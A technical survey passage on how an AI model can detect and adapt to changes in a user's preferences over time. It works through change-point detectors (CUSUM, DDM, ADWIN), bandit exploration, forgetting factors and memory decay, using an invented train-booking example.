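On abstracts, half of the improvement over using all the texts comes from training on fewer of them, since a random 30% gives the same gain. Selecting texts by score accounts for the other half. On reviews, selecting by score barely beats random selection.

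Another test casts more doubt on whether the score detects drift. The researchers varied α from zero to infinity, and the results stayed within 0.001. At infinity the novelty term no longer matters, so the system ranks texts only by the probability the general model assigns them and uses nothing it knows about the user. The choice between novelty and quality may have made no difference because the two were correlated in these data, but the results still can't show that measuring novelty helps.

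The score also doesn't distinguish a lasting change in the user from a temporary exception. The quality term can filter out gibberish, but a temporary exception is usually well written. If the train user asks for a direct train because she is travelling with her father, her request is fluent and new, so it would score highly. The system also selects 30% of the texts in every period, even when the user hasn't changed, so it can't detect that a user has stayed the same. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a user's texts with another person's for two periods and then switched back. The quality of the output hardly suffered, which shows that the system can adapt to an abrupt change. Someone building a drift detector would have learned more from whether the scores jumped when the author changed.

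### New topics, life events and elapsed time

A change of topic is common and easy to measure, but it is weak evidence. *TRACE* treats an abrupt change of subject as a sign that the user has given up. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which sets out rules for labelling developers' satisfaction with an AI assistant, puts an unrelated question under "cannot judge". The second rule seems safer. When Saito and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 the assistant's previous reply along with the user's message, the model's score fell from 26% to 20%, close to guessing. In one case, the user moved on from a reply about a search function by pasting in a line of code, and the model mistook this for dissatisfaction.

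A topic monitor tracks P(x), the mix of situations, but not P(y|x), what the user wants in each. Her operation wouldn't set it off if she kept taking the same Friday train to Lyon, but questions about trips to Italy would, even if she wants the same kind of train there. Such shifts can be large. In the *SPRInG* data, the meaning of researchers' abstracts moved about seven times as far between the first and last periods as it did between random samples of the same person's work. *SPRInG* explicitly doesn't assume that every such difference is a change in preference. An assistant can correct for topics by comparing her choices only within similar trips, such as long journeys she pays for herself.

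Reported life events are much rarer but can be more valuable, because they are the only sign in the list that can let the assistant avoid the mistake altogether. For example, a user may mention a knee operation before the assistant makes the first unwanted booking. But most events leave most of the assistant's beliefs about the user unaffected, and it has to infer which ones to update. Some users will also never mention the event.

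An assistant can always observe how much time has passed. If 20% of beliefs about what a user can physically manage go out of date each year, a belief that was right in January has an 89% chance of still being right in July and a 64% chance after two years. Elapsed time can't show what the user wants instead, and an assistant that relies on it alone would treat someone whose life hasn't changed like someone who has just left hospital. The assistant should measure the time from the last clear confirmation of the belief instead of the date of the note.

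### The self-confirming loop

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in spring the assistant offered the train user a more expensive direct train five times, and she took it once. It concludes that she accepts direct trains 20% of the time and cheap connections 90% of the time, so it starts booking only cheap connections. After the operation, she would accept a direct train 95% of the time, and she still accepts 70% of the cheap connections. The assistant's estimate for cheap connections slowly falls from 90% towards 70%, but its estimate for direct trains stays at 20% because it no longer offers any. Since 70% is more than 20%, it keeps booking cheap connections, and each booking she accepts seems to confirm that choice.

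Researchers study this problem with "bandits", named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. A greedy algorithm always chooses the option with the best record so far. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives the classic example of how this fails. The algorithm tries two options once each. If the better one fails and the worse one succeeds, it never tries the better one again. When the options succeed 80% and 50% of the time, this happens in 10% of cases. The paper also cites proofs that such failures remain substantially likely even when the algorithm starts with many trials of each option.

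*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) traces the failure to what it calls a decoy, a false model of the rewards that makes the wrong option look best but correctly predicts that option's results. In the example, the decoy is an imaginary woman who accepts 70% of cheap connections and 20% of direct trains. As long as the assistant books only cheap connections, nothing it observes can distinguish her from the real user. A greedy algorithm can get stuck on a decoy forever. It can avoid this if the results of one option reveal the value of the other, for instance if the two acceptance rates are known to add up to a fixed number. But a traveller who tolerates cheap connections and prefers direct trains wouldn't fit such a rule. These results also assume that rewards never change. If the user's wishes change, an estimate that was accurate can become a decoy.

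### Reserving trials for the option believed inferior

The solution is to occasionally try other options, even though they look worse. Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, study a learner that shows the user two options at a time and finds out only which one the user prefers. Preferences stay fixed for a while and then change at an unknown moment.

The Monitored Dueling Bandits algorithm reserves a fixed share of rounds for working through every possible pair of options, which means 45 pairs when there are ten options. A second algorithm, DETECT, first runs an ordinary learning method until it identifies a likely best option. It then pairs that option with each of the others in turn, so it monitors only nine pairs. If the option's recent results against any of the others differ enough from its earlier results, DETECT discards what it has learned and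 starts again. In simulations with changing preferences, both algorithms did better than methods built for fixed preferences.

The cost of these trials depends on what happens to the worse option. Let Δᵢ be the probability that the user prefers the best option to option i, minus one half. Researchers measure the loss from showing options i and j in two ways:

strong regret = (Δᵢ + Δⱼ) / 2

weak regret = min(Δᵢ, Δⱼ)

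Strong regret fits cases where the user has to live with both options, and weak regret fits cases where she can take the better one and ignore the other. If the user now prefers a direct train to a cheap connection 80% of the time, the cheap connection has a Δ of 0.3 and the direct train a Δ of 0. Showing her both adds 0.15 to strong regret and nothing to weak regret. DETECT relies on this, because its comparisons add no weak regret as long as the option it ranks first really is the best.

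An assistant can use the idea behind DETECT, but not the settings its theoretical guarantee requires. The guarantee needs at least 32 × ln(T) / δ² results per pair, where T is the total number of rounds and δ is the change in the probability of preferring one option to the other. For a user who makes 100 bookings, detecting even a complete reversal (δ = 1) would require 148 comparisons per pair.

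The right number of tests depends on how often people change. *Learning User Preferences in Non-Stationary Environments* (Huleihel, Pal and Shayevitz, 2021) presents a recommender that tests for changed tastes at random moments, with a probability proportional to the square root of the number of changes expected per user. Four times as many changes would justify twice as many tests. The recommender needs an upper limit on the number of changes in advance, which the change rates in the previous section could help set.

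### Showing a second train before booking

An assistant can harmlessly test a user's train preference by showing her two itineraries before buying either, one for 39 euros with two changes and a direct one for 59 euros. This comes close to the conditions of weak regret, since she can ignore the option she doesn't want and loses only a few seconds reading it. Secretly booking the direct train to see whether she complains would be a bad experiment, because she would pay twenty euros more without having agreed to it and might stay silent anyway.

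The comparison also makes her acceptance of the cheap connection far more informative. Say there is a 20% chance that she now prefers direct trains. If the assistant shows only the cheap connection, and people who prefer direct trains accept it 85% of the time while everyone else accepts it 90% of the time, her acceptance lowers that chance only slightly, to 19%. If it shows both trains, and people choose the one they prefer 90% of the time, choosing the cheap one lowers the chance to 3% and choosing the direct one raises it to 69%.

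An assistant can learn from a user's choice between two options only if she sees both. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Piecewise-Stationary Cascading Bandits* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) models users who read a ranked list from the top and stop at the first item they like. Items further down get no feedback because the user never looked at them, so the paper's algorithms put each item first in a fixed share of rounds. A travel assistant would learn nothing by listing a direct train fifth, but it can show that train beside its best guess, which avoids demoting the best guess.

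The prices should also differ enough to make the choice informative, since people waver when options are close. The assistant can't offer a comparison for every belief in every booking without returning to the user the work she wanted to hand over. It makes sense to use most comparisons to test beliefs that change often and that her ordinary choices never test, such as whether she can still manage two changes of train.

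## Testing a user's feedback for change

Each time the assistant proposes a train, the user accepts or rejects it, and the assistant can test her answers over time for change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant makes three proposals a week, and that she accepted 90% of the cheap connections it proposed before her operation and accepts 70% afterwards. Because she rejected some before the operation too, a single rejection doesn't prove that anything has changed.

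The three standard detectors for this task are CUSUM, DDM and ADWIN. CUSUM is the quickest if the builder knows roughly what change to expect, while DDM and ADWIN require less knowledge in advance.

### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, dates from 1954. It compares two explanations of the user's answers, an old pattern with probabilities p₀ and a new one with probabilities p₁. For each answer x, it adds the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities to a running sum, which can never fall below zero. Adibi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions*, give it in this form:

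S₀ = 0

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₙ) / p₀(xₙ)))

The alarm sounds when Sₙ reaches ln(γ), where γ is the average number of observations the builder wants between false alarms.

In the example, each acceptance adds ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25 and each rejection adds ln(0.3/0.1) = +1.10. A first rejection raises the sum from 0 to 1.10. If she then accepts five proposals in a row, the sum returns to zero and stays there until the next rejection. If she accepts only two before rejecting another, it rises to about 1.7. With γ = 1,000 the alarm threshold is 6.9, which an unbroken run of rejections starting from zero would reach on the seventh. On average, the sum loses 0.12 per proposal under the old pattern, so it keeps returning to zero, but it gains 0.15 per proposal under the new one.

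The floor at zero keeps a long good record from hiding a change. Without it, 100 proposals under the old pattern would take the sum to about −12, and after the operation it would take about 76 proposals to get back to zero. The floor also gives a rough date for the change. The running sum always equals the strongest evidence for a change across all possible starting dates, so the last time it stood at zero is the best estimate of when the new pattern began. An assistant can use this date to decide which bookings still describe the user.

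A survey by Gama (2013) gives a version that works directly on the answers, with x = 1 for a rejection and x = 0 for an acceptance:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + xₜ − δ), with an alarm when gₜ > λ

With δ = 0.186 and λ = 5.1, this is the same test as before on a different scale. This form makes it clearer that CUSUM compares the rejection rate with a dividing line, here 18.6%. The sum tends to rise if she rejects more than that and to fall if she rejects less. This makes the test poor at detecting changes smaller than the one the builder designed it to detect. If her acceptance rate falls only to 80%, her rejection rate of 20% is barely above the line, and the test will probably need more than a hundred proposals to raise the alarm.

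The Page-Hinkley test is a close relative that doesn't need the user's normal rejection rate in advance, because it compares each answer with the average so far:

mₜ = Σ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − δ), with an alarm when mₜ − min(m₁, …, mₜ) > λ

The sum runs over all answers up to the present, x̄ᵢ is the average of the first i answers, and δ is now the amount by which the rejection rate may exceed that average without counting as a change. However, when the rejection rate rises, the average gradually rises too. After 100 proposals with 10% rejections and 50 more with 30%, it has reached 16.7%, so each new rejection adds less to the sum than it did just after the operation. The builder still has to choose δ and λ. Gama notes that a higher λ means fewer false alarms but may cause the test to miss some changes.

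### How quickly any detector can react

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden worked out how short the detection delay can be. As Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2020), in *A Note on Online Change Point Detection*, recount, the best possible delay for a detector that averages at least γ observations between false alarms is about

delay ≈ ln(γ) / KL

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new pattern from the old. It measures how much evidence for the change one observation provides on average:

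KL = Σ p₁(x) × ln(p₁(x) / p₀(x))

If the acceptance rate falls from 90% to 70%, the KL divergence is 0.7 × (−0.25) + 0.3 × 1.10 = 0.154, which is also the CUSUM sum's average gain per observation after the change. With γ = 1,000, the delay is 6.9 / 0.154, or about 45 observations. At three proposals a week, the alarm for the train user would come about 15 weeks after the change. If her acceptance rate fell to 40% instead, the KL divergence would be 0.75 and the delay about 9 observations, or about three weeks.

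Tolerating more false alarms shortens the delay only a little, because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ. At an average of 1,000 proposals between false alarms, the builder sees one less than once every six years. If the builder accepts one every 100 proposals, or about every eight months, the delay falls only from 45 proposals to 30. The size of the change affects the delay far more, but the builder can't control it.

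These figures are asymptotic approximations. The ratio of the true delay to the formula's value approaches 1 as γ grows, but at γ = 1,000 the two can differ by several observations. The formula also gives an average for the worst case, in which the sum is at zero when the change occurs, and individual delays vary widely around that average. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no detector can beat CUSUM by this worst-case measure if the observations are independent and the builder knows both patterns exactly.

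Nobody knows in advance how often a particular user will accept trains after an operation. Yu and colleagues therefore study a test that doesn't need either rate. After each observation, it tries every possible date for the change and compares the average before that date with the average after it. They show that the delay is then at most proportional to

(σ² / κ²) × ln(Δ / α)

where σ measures the noise in the observations, κ is the size of the change, Δ is the number of observations before it and α is the probability of a false alarm. Because of the square, a change half as large takes about four times as many observations to detect. The guarantee also requires the old pattern to have lasted for some multiple of the same quantity. An assistant that has known a user for only a month therefore has little chance of detecting a moderate change in her preferences, since it has no reliable picture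 of what they were before. Yu and colleagues didn't try to find the smallest constants, so their result can't be converted into weeks, and they recommend setting the alarm threshold by simulation.

### DDM and its two levels

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced, monitors how often a model makes mistakes. Here a mistake means that the assistant expected the user to accept a train and she rejected it. After i predictions, DDM calculates the error rate pᵢ and its standard deviation:

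sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / i)

It stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It then compares the current values with this best performance:

warning: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min

alarm: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

At the warning level, the system starts saving new examples. If the error rate reaches the alarm level, it builds a new model from the examples saved since the warning and discards the older ones. If the error rate falls before then, the system treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model. Having two levels is useful for an assistant because it can become more careful about a belief without giving it up.

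Suppose the user rejected 10 of the first 100 proposals, and that this was her best record. Then p_min is 0.10 and s_min is 0.03, so the warning level is 0.16 and the alarm level is 0.19. If she now rejects exactly 30% of proposals, the warning comes after about 17 more proposals and the alarm after about 43. The alarm's delay is close to the 45 proposals for CUSUM, although the two detectors have different false alarm rates.

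DDM is slower to detect a change when an assistant has served someone well for years. Because pᵢ averages over everything since the last alarm, a longer good record dilutes the new rejections. If the user had made 300 bookings before the operation instead of 100, the alarm would take 62 proposals instead of 43, even though the alarm level would be lower. A variant called RDDM regularly removes old examples when a pattern has lasted a long time. Its developers, cited by Bayram and colleagues, report that it usually detects drift earlier.

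A lucky start causes the opposite problem. A user who normally rejects 10% of proposals has a 17% chance of rejecting at most one of the first 31. If she rejects exactly one, the alarm level drops to 0.127. If she then reaches 8 rejections in 80 proposals, which is her normal rate, pᵢ + sᵢ will be 0.134 and DDM will raise an alarm although nothing has changed. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021) point out in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* that DDM offers no guarantee about how often such errors occur.

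DDM did well in the original experiments. Gama and colleagues tested it with three learning algorithms on eight artificial data streams, each of which switched to a new pattern every 1,000 examples. With DDM, a neural network's final error rate fell from 35% to 0.2% on one stream and from 49% to 2% on another. A perceptron, the simplest of the three algorithms, gained little and did slightly worse with DDM on three streams. On census data from a single point in time, where no drift should occur, DDM never raised an alarm. But the train user makes three bookings a week and would need more than six years to produce 1,000 examples, so these results don't show how DDM performs on a stream as short as hers.

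### ADWIN and small samples

DDM compares the user's whole record with its best moment. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, looks for the point in the record where the old part stops matching the new. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that nobody has to guess in advance how quickly things will change. A window is the stretch of recent observations from which the system makes its estimate, and ADWIN lets it grow while the data look stable. After each new observation, it tries every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by at least ε_cut, it drops the older part and repeats the check on what is left. The threshold is

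ε_cut = √(ln(4n / δ) / (2m)), where m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of observations in the two parts, n is their total and δ is the tolerance for false alarms. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its true mean, whatever distribution the values follow. The n inside the logarithm corrects for the many splits ADWIN tries.

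This generality makes ADWIN less sensitive when data are scarce. With 50 observations on each side of the change and δ = 0.05, m is 25 and the threshold is √(8.99 / 50), or about 0.42. ADWIN would detect a fall in the user's acceptance rate from 90% to 45%, but not a fall to 70%. To detect the fall to 70% by comparing two equal halves, it would need about 267 observations in each, and collecting the second half alone would take 89 weeks.

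A builder should check which version of the formula a software library uses, because published versions differ. In Gama's survey, m is twice as large, which would lower the threshold in this example to 0.30. Bayram and colleagues require a difference of twice ε_cut.

Tests that assume more can detect smaller changes. STEPD, which Bayram and colleagues also describe, compares the success rate in a recent window, whose length the builder chooses beforehand, with the rate before it. With 45 acceptances out of 50 before the window and 35 out of 50 in it, the test statistic is 2.25 and the p-value is about 0.02. Lu and colleagues report thresholds of 0.05 for a warning and 0.003 for an alarm, so this drop would trigger only a warning. But the p-value applies to a single comparison. If the assistant repeats the test after every booking, the overall chance of a false alarm is much higher.

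Lu and colleagues report that ADWIN's designers proved limits on both false alarms and missed changes. Komiyama and colleagues consider this proof incomplete because it treats the length of the window as fixed, when it depends on the data. They prove instead that if the true average changes abruptly M times over T observations, the total error of ADWIN's estimates grows no faster than √(MT), apart from logarithmic factors. This holds however small the changes are, because a change that is too small to detect also adds little error to the estimate. However, the proof requires a much stricter δ. With that setting, their slightly different formula and 100 observations in all, the averages of two halves of 50 would have to differ by 0.74 for ADWIN to detect a change.

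### Many beliefs and few changes

An assistant that tests many beliefs about its user will raise more false alarms. Suppose it monitors 50 preferences, and every booking provides evidence about each of them. If each detector averages 1,000 bookings between false alarms, the assistant will get one about every 20 bookings. To return to one false alarm per 1,000 bookings overall, each detector needs γ = 50,000. The delay in detecting a fall from 90% to 70% then rises from 45 observations to about 70, again as an asymptotic approximation. That increase is moderate for monitoring fifty times as many preferences, but it adds about eight weeks for a user who books three trains a week.

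If changes are rare enough, most of a detector's alarms will be wrong even if its false alarm rate is low. Suppose 2% of beliefs change in a given month, and a detector catches 90% of the changes but also flags 5% of the beliefs that haven't changed. Out of 1,000 beliefs, 20 change and the detector catches 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the other 980. Only 18 of its 67 alarms, or about 27%, are right.

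The 2% monthly rate is roughly 20% a year, the rate assumed earlier for beliefs about what a user can physically manage. For a considered commitment that only 3% of people change each year, about 4% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, so a single alarm threshold for all beliefs is a poor choice. An alarm about whether she can handle stairs deserves some attention, but one about her refusal to fly is most likely false unless other evidence supports it.

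Reducing false alarms increases the share of alarms that are right more than catching the last few changes does. Flagging only 0.5% of unchanged beliefs would raise that share from 27% to 79%, while catching every change at the original false-alarm rate would raise it only to 29%. Other evidence of a change also helps. If a reported life event raises the probability of a changed belief from 2% to 30%, an alarm from the original detector is right 89% of the time.

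A sensitivity of 90% is also optimistic for a month of train bookings. Suppose the assistant makes 13 proposals in a month and raises an alarm if she rejects four or more. This rule gives a false alarm in 3.4% of months under the old pattern, but it detects a fall in her acceptance rate to 70% only 58% of the time, even if the change occurs on the first day of the month. About 26% of its alarms would be right. An alarm from such a rule is therefore a reason to look for more evidence, but not enough to rewrite the belief.

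### Pooling evidence across users and preferences

When a user gives little feedback, a system can also learn from other people's feedback. *Unifying Clustered and Non-stationary Bandits* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2020) proposes DyClu, an algorithm that does this for a recommender whose users' tastes can change abruptly. DyClu is a contextual bandit, which chooses among options with known features, such as price and number of changes, and learns from the user's response. It assumes that the average response is a weighted sum of these features. The list of weights, θ, represents a user's preferences, so a change of preference is a change in θ.

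Li and colleagues noticed that two questions have the same mathematical form: whether a user still has the preferences she had last month, and whether two users have the same preferences. In both cases the algorithm has two sets of observations and needs to know if one θ fits both. It estimates θ from each set separately and from both together, and then calculates

s = (‖X₁(θ̂₁ − θ̂₁₂)‖² + ‖X₂(θ̂₂ − θ̂₁₂)‖²) / σ²

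X₁ and X₂ contain the features of the options in the two sets, θ̂₁ and θ̂₂ are the separate estimates, θ̂₁₂ is the joint estimate, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A large s means the joint estimate predicts quite different responses than the separate estimates do, so the two sets probably come from different preferences.

DyClu applies this test to each new response and records whether it was surprising, given the user's current model. It leaves surprising responses out of the model so they can't distort it. When their share in a recent window exceeds the share expected from noise by more than a set margin, DyClu stores the old model and starts an empty one. It then compares the new model with all the others, including the outdated ones, and combines the data of those that match. After her operation, the train user would start with an empty model, but a few bookings might be enough to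 match her with other travellers who pay more to avoid changing trains. If her knee heals and she goes back to cheap connections, DyClu can reuse her own model from before the operation.

Pooling therefore mainly helps an assistant learn the new preference after it has detected a change. It helps much less with detecting the change, which still depends on the user's own responses. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, the formula gives a margin of 17 percentage points for a window of 50 responses and 27 for a window of 20.

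Li and colleagues compared DyClu with several other bandits in simulations with 1,000 options and 25 features. One was dLinUCB, a contextual bandit for changing preferences, which keeps a pool of models and adds a new one when the existing ones predict badly. DyClu had the lowest regret, or lost reward, of the practical methods when users fell into groups with fixed preferences, when preferences changed, and when users fell into groups and their preferences changed. dLinUCB came second by a wide margin in the setting with changes, for which it was designed. When preferences were fixed, adTS, another method for changing preferences, had high regret because it kept detecting changes that hadn't happened. This shows that false alarms can reduce reward if the system responds to each one by discarding what it knows.

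These simulations satisfied DyClu's assumptions, but real users may not. DyClu assumes that users share a limited number of clearly distinct preference patterns, and that a change in preference noticeably affects the response to a certain share of the options. It also assumes that the options vary enough to reveal every feature weight. An assistant that proposes only cheap connections violates this last assumption, so the test may fail to tell two different preferences apart. Adding users doesn't help if the assistant offers them all the same kind of train.

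The researchers also prepared a test with data from the music service Last.fm, but the changes in taste were artificial. They removed users with fewer than 800 observations and made each "hybrid user" by joining the records of three real people. A switch from one person's taste to another's is probably larger and more abrupt than most changes within one person. The train user, at three bookings a week, would also need more than five years to produce 800 observations.

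An assistant can also pool evidence across a single user's preferences. Komiyama and colleagues study "global changes", in which the values of all options change at once, as the readings in a factory do when a machine starts to fail. Their algorithm monitors every option and, when it detects a change in one, starts over with all of them. If all values change together, the algorithm doesn't have to reserve trials for options that look inferior, because a change will show up in the results of the option it already prefers.

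A knee operation is partly global in this sense, because it may affect her preferences about changes of train, walking distances and heavy luggage together, but not whether she likes the quiet carriage. If every booking gave the assistant independent evidence on two related preferences, and acceptance fell from 90% to 70% for both, each booking would provide twice as much information, and the detection delay would be about 22 bookings instead of 45. The gain depends on grouping preferences that changed together, since including one that hasn't changed only adds noise.

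### Which preferences provide enough feedback

The time a statistical test takes depends largely on how often the user reacts to the belief being tested. The table applies delays of about 45 and 9 observations to four preferences, using invented frequencies.

| Preference | Usable reactions | Acceptance falls from 90% to 70% | Acceptance falls from 90% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | 10 a day | 5 days | 1 day |
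| Changes of train | 3 a week | 15 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Type of restaurant | 1 a week | 45 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Type of holiday | 2 a year | 22 years | 4 to 5 years |

The figure for answer length is too optimistic, because all these tests treat the reactions as independent. If the user is in a hurry and cuts short ten answers in one morning, the detector counts ten pieces of evidence when there is only one. Counting at most one reaction per conversation would be safer and still produce a result within a few weeks for someone who uses the assistant every day.

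The table assumes that the assistant sees every rejection, but the user may say nothing about a train she didn't want. Suppose the share of unwanted bookings rises from 10% to 30% and she objects to only 21% of them, in line with Potts and Sudhof's figure of 79% for failures that pass without an overt sign. Objections then rise from 2.1% to 6.3% of bookings. KL falls to 0.028, and the delay rises from 45 bookings to about 246, or more than a year and a half, by which time her knee may have healed. Showing her two trains to choose from would avoid most of the added delay.

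Statistical tests are suitable for preferences that come up at least several times a week and produce visible reactions, such as preferences about routine purchases or the length, format and tone of answers. They can also catch a drastic change in a weekly habit within a month or two, though the assistant will make several bad bookings first. They are almost useless for rare decisions, such as where to spend a holiday or whether to accept a medical treatment, because the user will have decided long before the assistant has enough data.

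## Giving old evidence less weight

An assistant that relies on a drift detector adapts only after the detector raises an alarm, which may never happen for a preference that comes up twice a year. An assistant can also adapt without a detector, by giving each piece of evidence less weight as it gets older. Its picture of the user then changes gradually as she does, even if no change has been detected.

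### Windows and forgetting factors

The simplest method is a window of fixed length. The assistant estimates the user's acceptance rate from her last n answers and ignores all earlier ones. If her true rate is p, the standard error of the estimate, which is the typical size of its random error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 90%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with a window of 20 answers and 3 with a window of 100. The short window will therefore often show 85% or 95% when nothing has changed.

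Now suppose the train user's operation lowers her acceptance rate for cheap connections to 70%. Twenty proposals later, or after about seven weeks, the short window contains only new answers and shows 70% on average. The long window still contains 80 old answers and shows 86%. It needs 33 weeks to catch up. If we count both the noise and the lag, the typical error at seven weeks is about 0.10 for the short window and 0.16 for the long one, whereas before the operation the long window was the better of the two. The best length depends on how often she changes, which the builder has to guess. (ADWIN avoids the guess by shortening its window when the data change.)

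A forgetting factor β, a number below 1, makes old answers fade instead of cutting them off:

new estimate = β × old estimate + (1 − β) × latest answer

With β = 0.95, an answer keeps 36% of its original weight after 20 new ones and 10% after 45. Once the assistant has collected enough answers, this average is about as precise as a window of (1 + β) / (1 − β) answers, here 39. After the rate changes, the average with the forgetting factor gets halfway to the new rate in 14 proposals, while the window of 39 needs 20. But after 39 proposals the window contains no old answers, while the forgetting factor still gives them 14% of the weight.

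Lu and colleagues describe a detector, ECDD, that tracks errors with the same kind of average. Its developers recommend giving the newest observation a weight of 0.2 (β = 0.8), which makes the average as noisy as a plain average of the last nine observations. For the train user, the standard error would be 0.10.

Both methods measure an answer's age by the number of newer answers, not by elapsed time. If she doesn't travel for a year, her old answers lose no weight, even though a knee could heal or get worse in that time. At two holiday bookings a year, a forgetting factor of 0.95 would take more than 22 years to reduce an answer to a tenth of its original weight.

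### Combining a short average with a long one

Since a short window is quick and a long average is steady, an assistant could use both. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, do this in a mechanism called PAMU. After every turn of a conversation, it scores five features of style: tone, emotional tone, length, density of information and formality. For each one it calculates a sliding-window average and an exponential average (the kind with a forgetting factor) and mixes them:

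estimate = w × window average + (1 − w) × exponential average

PAMU then turns the five estimates into an instruction in the prompt, such as a request for brief and humorous answers. It also uses the gap between the two averages as a sign of change. When the user's style changes, the window average moves first, which opens a gap that closes once the slower average catches up. If the gap is large compared with the noise in both averages, PAMU can rewrite the prompt.

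One weakness of PAMU is that it measures the length, density and formality of the assistant's own replies, which creates another form of the self-confirming loop. If the assistant has been writing long answers, the average length goes up and PAMU prompts the assistant to write more of them, whether or not the user likes them.

Sun and colleagues added PAMU to four existing memory systems and tested them on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with questions about facts mentioned in them. They used F1 scores, which measure how well an answer matches the reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. On questions about time, the score of one system, A-MEM, rose from 17.6 to 23.2 with the model LLaMA-7B. On questions that could be answered from a single session, the gain with a smaller model was less than one point.

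These gains don't show that PAMU follows changing preferences. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) found no updates or deletions of remembered information before the questions in the LoCoMo memory test, so the test contains no changed preference to follow. In PAMU's own results, A-MEM's average score on F1 and a second measure of word overlap rose from 16.11 without PAMU to 22.35 with it, but a fixed style profile from the first five turns already raised the score to 19.47, so more than half of the gain required no tracking.

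The only real change of preference in the study occurs in a five-message dialogue that the researchers wrote. The user first wants jokes, then a thorough explanation of quantum computing. Human raters judged the style consistent 94% of the time with PAMU and 35% without it. But this user explicitly asks for more detail, so an assistant could simply follow her request.

The paper's comparison with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, is more useful to a builder. Such a filter moves its estimate towards each new observation by a fraction K:

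K = P / (P + R)

P is the uncertainty about the present value just before the observation, and R is the noise in the observation. A forgetting factor is the special case in which K is constant. In a full Kalman filter, P grows between observations, so the first booking after a long gap moves the estimate further than the third booking in a week.

### The probability that a belief still holds

The same idea works for a belief that is either true or stale, such as "does not mind changing trains". Let c be the change rate per year, and suppose that the risk of a change is the same at every moment. To last a year, the belief has to survive two half-years with equal chances, so the chance of surviving each one is √(1 − c). In general,

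P(still true after t years) = (1 − c)ᵗ

With c = 20%, this gives the 89% mentioned earlier for a belief that nobody has confirmed for six months, so the chance that it is stale is 11%. After one month, that chance is only 1.8%.

Now the user asks whether a station has a lift. Suppose this question is ten times likelier from someone who has stopped tolerating changes of train than from someone who hasn't. By Bayes' rule, the assistant should multiply the odds of staleness by ten:

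six months: 0.106 / 0.894 = 0.118, × 10 = 1.18, a probability of 54%

one month: 0.018 / 0.982 = 0.019, × 10 = 0.19, a probability of 16%

The same clue means the older belief is probably out of date, but the newer one is probably still true. An assistant without a decay rate has no reason to treat the two beliefs differently.

This calculation is one step of the first section's formula for tracking a hidden state, with only two states, "holds" and "stale". The next step starts from the result, so if another month goes by without evidence, the 54% becomes 55%. Whether that much doubt justifies asking her depends on how bad a wrong booking would be for her.

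Evidence can also make a belief less likely to be out of date. Suppose that instead of asking about lifts, she sees a cheap train and a direct train side by side and picks the cheap one, and that this choice is ten times more likely if the old belief still holds than if it doesn't. The chance that the belief is out of date then falls from 11% to 1.2%, the same as for a belief confirmed with certainty 19 days ago.

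Treating the risk of change as constant is a simplification. The real risk is concentrated around events such as an operation, so a reported event should immediately raise the probability that she has changed. The formula also leaves out the possibility that she changes back.

### What fades although it is still true

Lowering confidence in an old belief does harm only when a system deletes the belief, or leaves it out of the prompt, because its weight is low.

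An allergy is the clearest case, since a user may mention it once and need the assistant to know it years later. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, tested assistants that run on the user's device and must shrink their working memory of a conversation to save space. In 100 constructed conversations, users mentioned allergies, medicines and similar facts in passing between everyday requests. When the assistant kept 20% of its memory and had to choose what to keep before the relevant question came, it recalled these facts 0% to 1% of the time, compared with 97% with full memory. In 99% of the failures, it asked the user for the missing fact instead of inventing one.

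Limited space caused these losses, not decay with age. But the selection rules scored each piece of the conversation by how recent it was or how much attention the model had paid to it, and a decay rule that relies on such signals would make the same mistake. The best rule ranked the health facts above about 70% of the other material, but only the top 4% fitted in the space left after reserving room for the start and end of the conversation. Recall reached 80% only when the assistant kept 60% of its memory.

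Some systems let a memory fade when it goes unused. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a decay function based on the time since the system last retrieved an entry successfully. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, warns that deleting the least recently used entries can remove knowledge that is rarely needed but essential. The opposite error, keeping an outdated entry because it is often retrieved, matters just as much here. Frequent retrieval shows that an entry is relevant, but establishing that it is true takes evidence from the user. The assistant retrieves "fine with changes" for every train booking, so the entry stays fresh for as long as she travels, although she hasn't confirmed it since January.

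A model that stores preferences in its trained weights can also lose a user's preferences while that user is inactive. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *An Efficient LLM-based Evolutional Recommendation with Locate-Forget-Update Paradigm* that updating a shared recommendation model with only new data made its recommendations worse for users who had been inactive. Those users' preferences may not have changed, but the new data came from other people.

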